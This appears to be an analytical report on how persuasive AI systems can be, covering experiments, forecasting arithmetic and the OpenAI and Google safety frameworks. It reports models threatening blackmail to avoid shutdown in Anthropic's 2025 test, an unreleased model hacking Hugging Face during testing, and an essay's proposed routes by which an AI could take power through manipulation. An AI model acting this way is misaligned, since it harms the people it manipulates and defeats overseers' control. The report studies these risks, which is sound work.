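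Isolation and group pressure explain much of what remains. In Asch's and Milgram's experiments, a few people who refused to go along removed most of the pressure on everyone else. A closed community keeps such people away by separating members from old friends and surrounding them with believers. A lonely person who talks mainly to an agreeable chatbot is in a milder version of the same situation, free to leave but without anyone who disagrees. This requires no new technique of mind control, and it suggests that regular contact with somebody who will say an idea sounds wrong is a simple protection.

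### Getting compliance without changing someone's mind

An engineer with access to a dangerous system may be easier to deceive, pay or threaten than to convert. Fraud can succeed if the victim holds one false belief, such as that a request comes from the boss. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. He thought he was following his employer's instructions, so the criminals didn't have to persuade him to betray it. The case shows that this kind of deception can work, but not how many similar attempts failed.

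Controlled studies do measure how often AI-run scams succeed, but they use harmless imitations. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received an ordinary bulk message, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts and 54% for messages produced entirely by AI. The groups were too small to detect a moderate difference between the experts and the AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested a slower kind of deception, in which people exchanged messages with a stranger for a week before receiving a harmless request. When the stranger was an AI, 46% complied, compared with 18% when it was a person. This study was also small, and neither experiment shows how many people would have given their savings to a real scammer.

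A bribe can work without making anyone believe something false. In an informal test on a prediction-market website, a man promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no" and invited other users to change his mind. After a month he settled it as "yes", partly because they had pledged about $4,000 to charity. We can't infer what an engineer would want for a serious crime from what one man accepted for a trivial favour, but the test illustrates that an AI's power to bribe depends more on its money than on its eloquence.

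Whether an AI can blackmail someone depends on what it knows about them. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at an invented firm, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him. The experiment shows that models will attempt blackmail in such a setting, but the executive was fictional, so it doesn't measure how often real people would give in. Researchers can't ethically measure this by blackmailing people, and real victims have good reason to keep quiet, so any count of reported cases is a lower bound. Requiring a second person's approval for important actions would protect a dangerous system better than relying on staff who are hard to persuade.

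## Deciding whether the human record sets a ceiling for stronger AI

People who doubt that AI will ever be extraordinarily persuasive often argue that no AI will override an unwilling mind, because no hypnotist, brainwasher or practitioner of neuro-linguistic programming has shown that they can. Forecasters who accept this inference can rule out the most frightening kinds of superpersuasion. Otherwise, they have to ask how much more persuasive AI could be than the best human persuaders.

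### What the inference needs

The argument has three premises:

1. No human technique has ever overridden an unwilling person's judgement.
2. If such a technique were possible, people would have found it by now.
3. An AI has no means of influence that people lack.

The first premise goes beyond the evidence. Orne and Evans showed that the best-known demonstrations of hypnotic coercion were worthless as evidence. They could not ethically test whether coercion was possible, so we can say only that nobody has demonstrated it.

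How much the human record tells us about the limits of persuasion depends on how hard people have looked for stronger methods. There has been little laboratory research on the subject, but swindlers, recruiters and interrogators have been experimenting for thousands of years, often with a lot to gain. If some short phrase worked on almost everyone, one of them would probably have stumbled on it and others would have copied it. The lack of any such known phrase is good evidence against a simple trick, but much weaker evidence against a method that needs more facts than a person can remember, or a different year-long conversation with each target, because hardly anyone could have tried it.

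The third premise is false as stated, since no human can write 294 relevant words in under a second. A sceptic who wants to keep the argument has to claim that none of an AI's extra abilities would help it override an unwilling mind. That may be true, but hypnotists' failures are not evidence for it.

Alchemists spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Their failure was a good reason to expect nothing from the next recipe of heating and mixing, but it set no limit on physicists, who can now do it in minute quantities with particle accelerators. Similarly, the failure of past influence techniques removes one reason to expect extraordinary persuasive power from an AI, but it doesn't show where that power would end.

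### Ten words and half a chess set

In 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He is almost certainly right, but his example involves a very short message, a target in no danger of suicide, and an act he has strong reasons to refuse. It doesn't justify the same confidence about a longer message, a more vulnerable person or a smaller request.

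Caplan himself thinks longer messages can have a large effect. In the same interview, he said his Twitter polls indicated that one of his books had persuaded hundreds of people to have children. The polls had no control group. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who was expecting a child, estimated a 10% or 20% chance that the book had tipped his own decision. Caplan also thought it very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a biased news source for years without absorbing its views.

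Even within the ten-word limit, deception can kill someone who has no wish to die. A trusted electrician could do it by saying, "The power is off, so you can touch that wire." This doesn't refute Caplan, who was talking about suicide, but anyone estimating harm has to count such deaths.

A more general argument for a low ceiling is that intelligence can't make up for a lack of resources. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it started with too few pieces. Prisons hold plenty of clever people, and few of them persuade anyone to release them. A chatbot may be in the same position. It has only words, so it can't offer a lonely customer a ride in a fast car, as a salesman can. It also may know little about the person and can't stop them closing the window.

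The contests with expert persuaders partly support this argument. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, called their results "definitive", and for text at full speed they are. But these models had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters when they had to write at human speed and length. That is weak evidence about a chatbot on someone's phone, which doesn't have to wait a minute and a half before answering. The chess analogy implies that there is a limit but doesn't show where it is, because the number of pieces a chess program can spare depends on how much better it is than its opponent.

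The tie at human speed could mean that champion debaters are already nearly as persuasive as anyone can be in a 55-word reply. Or these models may just happen to be about as good as the debaters. Researchers could find out by repeating the contest at human speed with each new generation of models. Repeated ties would suggest a ceiling for short text, whereas a growing lead for the models would show that the debaters had been well below it.

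### Whether the best human persuaders are near the limit

Some sceptics doubt that extraordinary persuaders exist at all. Famous politicians typically rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and there is no clear case of someone doing it repeatedly in different political systems. Persuasion may leave little room for skill. On this view, it is closer to noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw even against a superintelligence, than to chess, which has enough depth for a handful of people to beat everyone else. The sceptics reason that audiences are unpredictable and push back, and add that even hypnosis works only on people who want it to.

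Luck could produce a few apparent geniuses. If 1,000 equally able people each had a one in 1,000 chance of taking over a country, we would expect one to succeed, and biographers would credit his success to talent. But the contests with AI directly tested whether skill carries over to new audiences, and it does. The tournament winners and the elite debaters both moved new people a few points further than ordinary panel members did. Conversations about British policy are very different from founding a movement, so this doesn't settle what made any dictator successful, but it does show that the differences between people in this task are real and fairly modest.

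Modest differences in how persuasive people are don't show that the limit is close to human ability. Human sprinters differ little in speed, yet a car is much faster than any of them. Critics of the low ceiling make a similar point about temperature. An ancient Athenian who assumed that the coldest weather he had ever felt, say 4°C, was the coldest possible would have been wrong by 277 degrees. Scientists determined absolute zero through experiment and theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of persuasion.

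The critics are right that the best case of persuasion on record need not be the maximum possible. However, their analogy doesn't show how much higher the maximum is, and the comparison with noughts and crosses doesn't show that it is close. Hitler joined a party of about 55 members and ruled Germany within 14 years, but examples like this don't separate his skill from the circumstances he exploited.

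Evolution might be a reason to think people are already near the limit of persuasion. A reader commenting on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that persuading others has long helped people have children, whereas proving theorems has not, so the human mind is probably much better adapted to persuasion than to mathematics. That is a sensible reason to expect AI to surpass us later in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution improved persuaders with limited speaking speed and memory, and it adapted listeners to such persuaders.

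Critics also argue that an AI could combine the skills of many people. Every successful salesman or cult leader fails with most of the people he meets, but different people fall for different persuaders, so a system that could imitate all of them might succeed with most people. How much this would add depends on the overlap. Suppose 20 persuaders can each win over 3% of the population:

| Who falls for each persuader | Share that a perfect combination could win over |
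|---|---|
| The same people every time | 3% |
| People unrelated to those who fall for the others | 46% |
| Entirely different people every time | 60% |

The last two figures assume that the AI knows which approach to use on whom, or can try all 20 without putting anyone on guard. The evidence so far counts against that assumption. Giving chatbots people's opinions, age and party added only half a point, less than we would expect if people differed greatly in what persuades them and this information revealed how. People may still differ in ways that such data don't show. Some of the skills also don't transfer to a chatbot. Another reader of the essay notes that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words.

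### When a small advantage might be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power without being much more persuasive than people. The AI could back several ambitious people, drop those who made no progress and help the rest take over a country, as dictators have done without AI. Lenin failed for years before a war created an opportunity for him, and an AI could also wait for an opportunity.

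If 100 such people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. In practice, they would depend on the same crises and compete for the same offices, and investigators who caught one might find the others. The true figure could be far lower, but many attempts would still help an AI that needs only one of them to work.

The essay also cites people with "AI psychosis" as proof that existing chatbots can take over human minds, and concludes that a superintelligence would easily raise "vast hordes" of followers. The cases don't support that, because some of those people were already ill and nobody set out to give them those particular beliefs. To raise followers, a superintelligence would have to steer such people towards a particular goal and keep them capable of pursuing it.

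Its most interesting suggestion is that the first target might be the head of an AI company. People in that position have already bet their careers on AI turning out well, and their products reach close to a billion users. An AI would only have to strengthen such a person's beliefs and suggest what to do next. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The ceiling inference offers no protection here, because even if no AI could override an unwilling mind, one might still influence a person who already leans its way.

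Wiblin put to Caplan a related argument that he credited to Holden Karnofsky. The human population grows by about 1% a year and a new person takes 15 to 20 years to become useful, while anyone with the hardware can copy an AI at once. Machines no smarter than people could therefore win by outnumbering them. This didn't worry Caplan as long as humans programmed the machines to serve human ends. His answer is about the copies' goals, so it doesn't help estimate how persuasive they could be. It also doesn't account for humans who would order a million copies to manipulate voters.

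Opponents can make copies as well. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes how a man let a crowd talk him into settling a bet as "yes", although he had given himself about an 80% chance of holding out. He concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", because the harder one side pushed him, the harder the other side pushed back. A reader objected that with peer pressure, others join in instead of pushing back, as when one person urges a friend to drink and soon the whole group is chanting.

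Unusually, both sides of the bet could read every appeal on a public page. A chatbot talks to each user in private, so its opponents may not know there is anything to answer. Numbers therefore help most when the persuasion is hidden, and when each success is useful by itself. They help less in an open election campaign, where a rival can reply.

### Levels of superpersuasion

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different levels of power:

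| Level | What the AI could do | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuader | Match an average person | Passed, in text |
| Expert | Match champion debaters and professional fundraisers | Passed, in text, but with no lead over coached debaters at human speed and length |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause it has chosen | Not shown |
| Personal leader of millions | Do this to a huge number of people, with a different message for each | Not shown; copying is easy, but few people agree to talk and tailoring has added little |
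| Hypnotic power | Make people act against their character by means nobody understands | No good evidence, from humans or AI |
| Total control | Produce any action at will with words or sounds | None |

The human record shows that the third level is possible for some followers in some circumstances. An AI that reached it could approach the fourth largely by being copied, if people would listen. No similar route leads from the fourth level to the last two, which would require a different kind of influence.

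The difficulty of testing and predicting a living brain is a better reason to doubt that total control is possible than the failures of hypnotists, because it applies to an AI as well. The argument for total control is that any action a body can perform must have some brain state that would cause it, and some sequence of sounds might produce that state, since attackers can fool image-recognition software with changes too small for a person to notice. But the attackers usually study the software's inner workings or make a great many attempts on it. Nobody has that access to a living brain, and a person remembers the failed attempts. Brain activity may also be too chaotic to predict for more than a moment.

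### What more claims, data, voice and time could add

Of these, we can calculate a rough figure only for the number of claims. In the contests, increasing the claims per conversation from 12 to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If claims caused that gain and the trend continued, 74 claims would add another 2.6 points. Adding 10 points instead would take about 540 claims, or nearly 40 a minute in a 14-minute conversation. Most people couldn't take in that many, so a reader's attention limits how much even a very capable model can gain by adding claims.

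A model could also make each claim more persuasive. The slowed AI used about 12 claims to achieve what the coached debaters did with fewer than five. On the same rough assumptions, a model that made its usual number of claims, each as persuasive as the debaters', would gain another three or four points.

Developers would need a way to train models to be more persuasive, and some sceptics think they lack one because nobody can measure how persuasive a single reply is. Hackenburg and colleagues found a usable signal when they picked replies by their predicted effect, but it did little to make leading commercial models more persuasive. A reader of *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests affiliate marketing as a better source of data, since every sale would show that a message had worked. A company with millions of customers could collect far more data this way than any university. It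 would learn to sell products, but might or might not learn to change people's political views.

Access to personal data has made chatbots very little more persuasive about policy, but an assistant that had read someone's messages for years would know much more than the chatbots in those experiments did. The best hint that this extra knowledge could matter is that OpenAI's o3 won its persuasion game far more often when it could see the listener's survey answers, though only a few games tested this. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes simulating a person and testing arguments on the simulation. This would work only if the simulation responded as the person would. A cruder version, choosing replies by their predicted effect, has not produced large gains.

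Voice could make AI more or less persuasive, and we can't tell which from the contests with debaters and canvassers because they were all in text. Canvassers' conversations had somewhat smaller effects by phone than on the doorstep, which suggests that a visitor's effect doesn't come from voice alone. Speech would also slow the AI down. At 150 words a minute, one of its typical replies would take two minutes to say, so a spoken chatbot would lose part of the advantage in volume that it has in text. Voice matters more for deception, as in the fake video call at Arup. A fair test of voice's effect on persuasion would give the same model the same time with each person, using speech for half of them and text for the rest.

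Long acquaintance has the widest range of plausible effects. Years of watching Fox News seem to have persuaded about one in nine viewers who did not already agree with it, yet eight weeks of using a secretly biased assistant barely changed people's views. In the small experiment where people exchanged messages with a stranger for a week, they complied more often when the stranger was an AI, which suggests that an AI can earn trust at least as fast as a person can. To measure the effect of acquaintance itself, researchers would need to have the same AI make the same request to some people on the first day, to others after a month, and to the rest after a year.

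## Working through an estimate with numbers

Even without a reliable upper limit on AI persuasion, a forecaster can roughly estimate what current systems could do. The forecaster first turns a claim into a quantity with a unit, then lists every number that quantity depends on and marks whether each comes from data or is a guess.

Three common claims make good examples: that campaign chatbots could swing public opinion, that a popular assistant could quietly tilt it, and that chatbots could severely harm a few people.

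| Estimate | Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign | Adults the campaign contacts | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| | Take-up | 1% | Assumed, but close to the two known figures, 0.9% and 1.7% |
| | Effect at once | 12.9 points | Measured in paid participants |
| | Effect after ten months | 1.9 points | Measured in the participants who answered again |
| Quiet assistant | Effect on users | 1 percentage point | Measured over eight weeks |
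| | Share of the population using it | 50% | Assumed |
| Rare severe harm | Users | 1 billion | Assumed, though the largest services are near this size |
| | Users harmed | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed, with no data behind it |

### An open campaign

If 1% of a million adults talk to the campaign's chatbot, it has 10,000 conversations. Each moves a person by 12.9 points on average, for a total of 129,000 points, or 0.13 points per adult across the whole million. After ten months, the average effect on the 10,000 people who talked to the chatbot is 1.9 points, or 0.02 points per adult across the million.

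The confidence interval for the ten-month effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the population figure could be from 0.004 to 0.03 points. The immediate effect is more certain. It is the sum of the elite debaters' 8.3 points and the AI's lead of 4.6, and Hackenburg and colleagues give an interval for each. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range of 9.9 to 15.8 points, which is at least as wide as the true interval and equals 0.10 to 0.16 points across the population.

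The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who answer a campaign's text respond like paid study participants. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly unfavourable (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable (the 75th), perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. A campaign that mostly attracts its own supporters should therefore expect less than 0.13.

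### A quiet assistant

Suppose half the population uses an assistant that favours one side of a policy question whenever the subject comes up. In Kalla's field experiment, a chatbot like this moved its users by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. If the assistant has the same effect on its users and none on anyone else, opinion in the whole population moves by about half a point.

This figure can't be compared directly with the campaign's 0.13, which is a movement along an agreement scale. But Kalla also measured the effect of an open conversation on the yes-or-no question, and it moved people by 21 percentage points. With a take-up of 1%, that is 0.21 points across the population. The quiet assistant has about a twentieth of the effect on each person, but it reaches 50 times as many people, so its effect on the population is more than twice as large. The campaign would need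 a take-up of about 2.4% to match that effect.

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse this result. Assuming equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier answers, each of Kalla's figures has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The effect of the open conversation could therefore be between about 17 and 25 points, or 0.17 to 0.25 across the population. The effect of the quiet assistant could be between −3 and 5 points among its users, or −1.5 to 2.5 across the population. Greater reach can make up for a weaker effect, but this experiment can't show that it does here.

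The half-point estimate has a second problem because Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a biased assistant would argue for the same side with everyone. If it argues for yes, it can't convert users who already say yes. If they make up half the users, and the assistant does nothing to keep them from changing their minds, the estimate falls to a quarter of a point.

### Rare severe harm

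If chatbots severely harm 1 in 100,000 users, for example by feeding a delusion, they would harm 10,000 people out of a billion users. A trial that gave the chatbot to 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance of including even one such case. A trial would need about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance.

Seeing a case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people come to the same harm without a chatbot. Suppose that happens to 1 person in 10,000 over the length of the trial, and the chatbot adds 1 in 100,000. Researchers would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

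Nobody has measured this rate, so it has no confidence interval. The best substitute is the range of rates that would be plausible if a trial of 3,000 people found no cases, which is zero to about 1 in 1,000. Among a billion users, that is between zero and about a million people.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows the estimate with one input changed at a time. The ranges come from data where data exist. Both figures for take-up come from the midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites. The low figure counts only people who kept talking for an hour or more, and the high one counts everyone who replied.

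| Estimate | Input changed | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign (0.13 points at once) | Effect of one conversation: 9.9 or 15.8 points | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| | People know the chatbot's goal, which roughly halves the effect, or don't | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | Delay: ten months or one month | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| | Take-up: 0.17% or 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Quiet assistant (0.5 percentage points) | Share of users who could still move to its side: half or all | 0.25 | 0.5 |
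| | Share of the population using it: 10% or 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| | Effect on users: −3 or 5 percentage points | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Rare severe harm (10,000 people) | Users: 100 million or 2 billion | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| | Rate: 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The one-month figure is based on the earlier study of 19 models, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect remained in one version of the conversation and 42% in another.

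The campaign forecast depends far more on take-up and delay than on the remaining doubt about how persuasive the AI is. Counting how many people answer such texts, and how long they talk, could change the forecast tenfold, while another experiment on the immediate effect would hardly change it. For the assistant, the effect on users matters most, so a larger version of Kalla's experiment would be worth the money. The estimate for severe harm depends almost entirely on the rate, which is a guess.

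Changing one input at a time makes a forecast look more certain than it is. If take-up and the ten-month effect are both at their lowest values, the campaign moves the population by 0.0007 points. If both are at their highest, the shift is 0.056 points, about 80 times as much. Both extremes are unlikely, but a forecaster who reports "0.02 points" without a range hides most of the uncertainty.

### Mistakes that inflate the result

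Effects from experiments that measure different outcomes can't be meaningfully added together. AI moved agreement by 12.9 points, petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and donations by 21.3 percentage points of a £1 bonus. The sum, 53.9, has no unit, so a forecaster has to pick the effect that matches the claim.

A forecaster can also go wrong by treating repeated conversations as independent. Suppose one conversation wins over 20% of opponents. If each new conversation won over 20% of those who were left, ten would win over 89% in total. But if the same 20% are the only people open to the argument, the total after ten conversations will still be 20%. The people left after the first conversation are those it failed to persuade, and the second will repeat many of the same facts, so the total is probably well below 89%. Trust that builds up over time would raise the total. Only an experiment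 that varies the number of conversations could show where the total falls between 20% and 89%.

The last mistake is using a result from hypnosis as a multiplier, such as multiplying 12.9 by 1.42 to forecast 18.3 points for a "hypnotic" chatbot. The 1.42 comes from the 42% reduction in pain that hypnosis with a direct suggestion produced in highly suggestible volunteers. That result doesn't measure how much hypnosis adds to an argument, so the multiplier should be 1 until somebody measures that.

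### What OpenAI does with persuasion

AI companies need estimates like these when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Several have published frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk on a scale from low to critical. The grades for persuasion rested on weak evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for political persuasion mainly because people who read its messages judged them persuasive. Such judgements rarely match how much a message changes people's views.

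OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Under the framework, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It planned to rely on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

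The first two estimates support OpenAI's decision in a narrow sense. A shift of half a percentage point in opinion could decide a referendum, but nobody can convert it into deaths or dollars. The third estimate doesn't support the decision. If a severe psychotic episode counts as a grave injury, 10,000 of them would meet the definition of severe harm. So would 2,000, which takes a rate of only 1 in 500,000. Persuasion would then be severe enough to track, but no trial before release could detect so low a rate, so a rule that tracks only measurable risks would leave out this kind of harm however many people it affected.

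The framework may change soon. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026. The reasons concerned hacking, not persuasion. The company's Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

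OpenAI (2026) addresses manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three tiers of capability. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and provides neither the estimates nor the tiers, so outsiders have no threshold to check.

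The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even this threshold might not cover the third estimate, because 10,000 people harmed separately over a year are hard to describe as one incident.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand. The arithmetic supports this for rare harm, because only a service with a huge number of users could compare groups of 16 million. But without a comparison group, monitoring could only count people in trouble, not show how many of them the chatbot had harmed.

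### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google did the opposite and added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the threshold, because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

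Unlike OpenAI's old grades, this threshold is supported by suitable experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's attitudes and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues used the same design in their randomised tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

Such tests can show that a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but they can't show that it has crossed the threshold, because Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe scale". Readers could disagree about whether 12.9 points is substantial, given that 1.9 points remained ten months later. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about much of the latest update but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited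 external accountability.

An outsider could check a threshold that specified a behaviour, a human comparison, a delay and a number. Google might, for instance, set the threshold at raising donations by 10 percentage points more than professional fundraisers do. In the Save the Children experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 would have met this threshold on the day, when its lead was 14.7 points, but not four and a half months later, when its lead was 1.4 points. Google would therefore have to choose the delay before seeing the results. The threshold would still apply only to average effects, so a model could stay well below it and harm 10,000 people.
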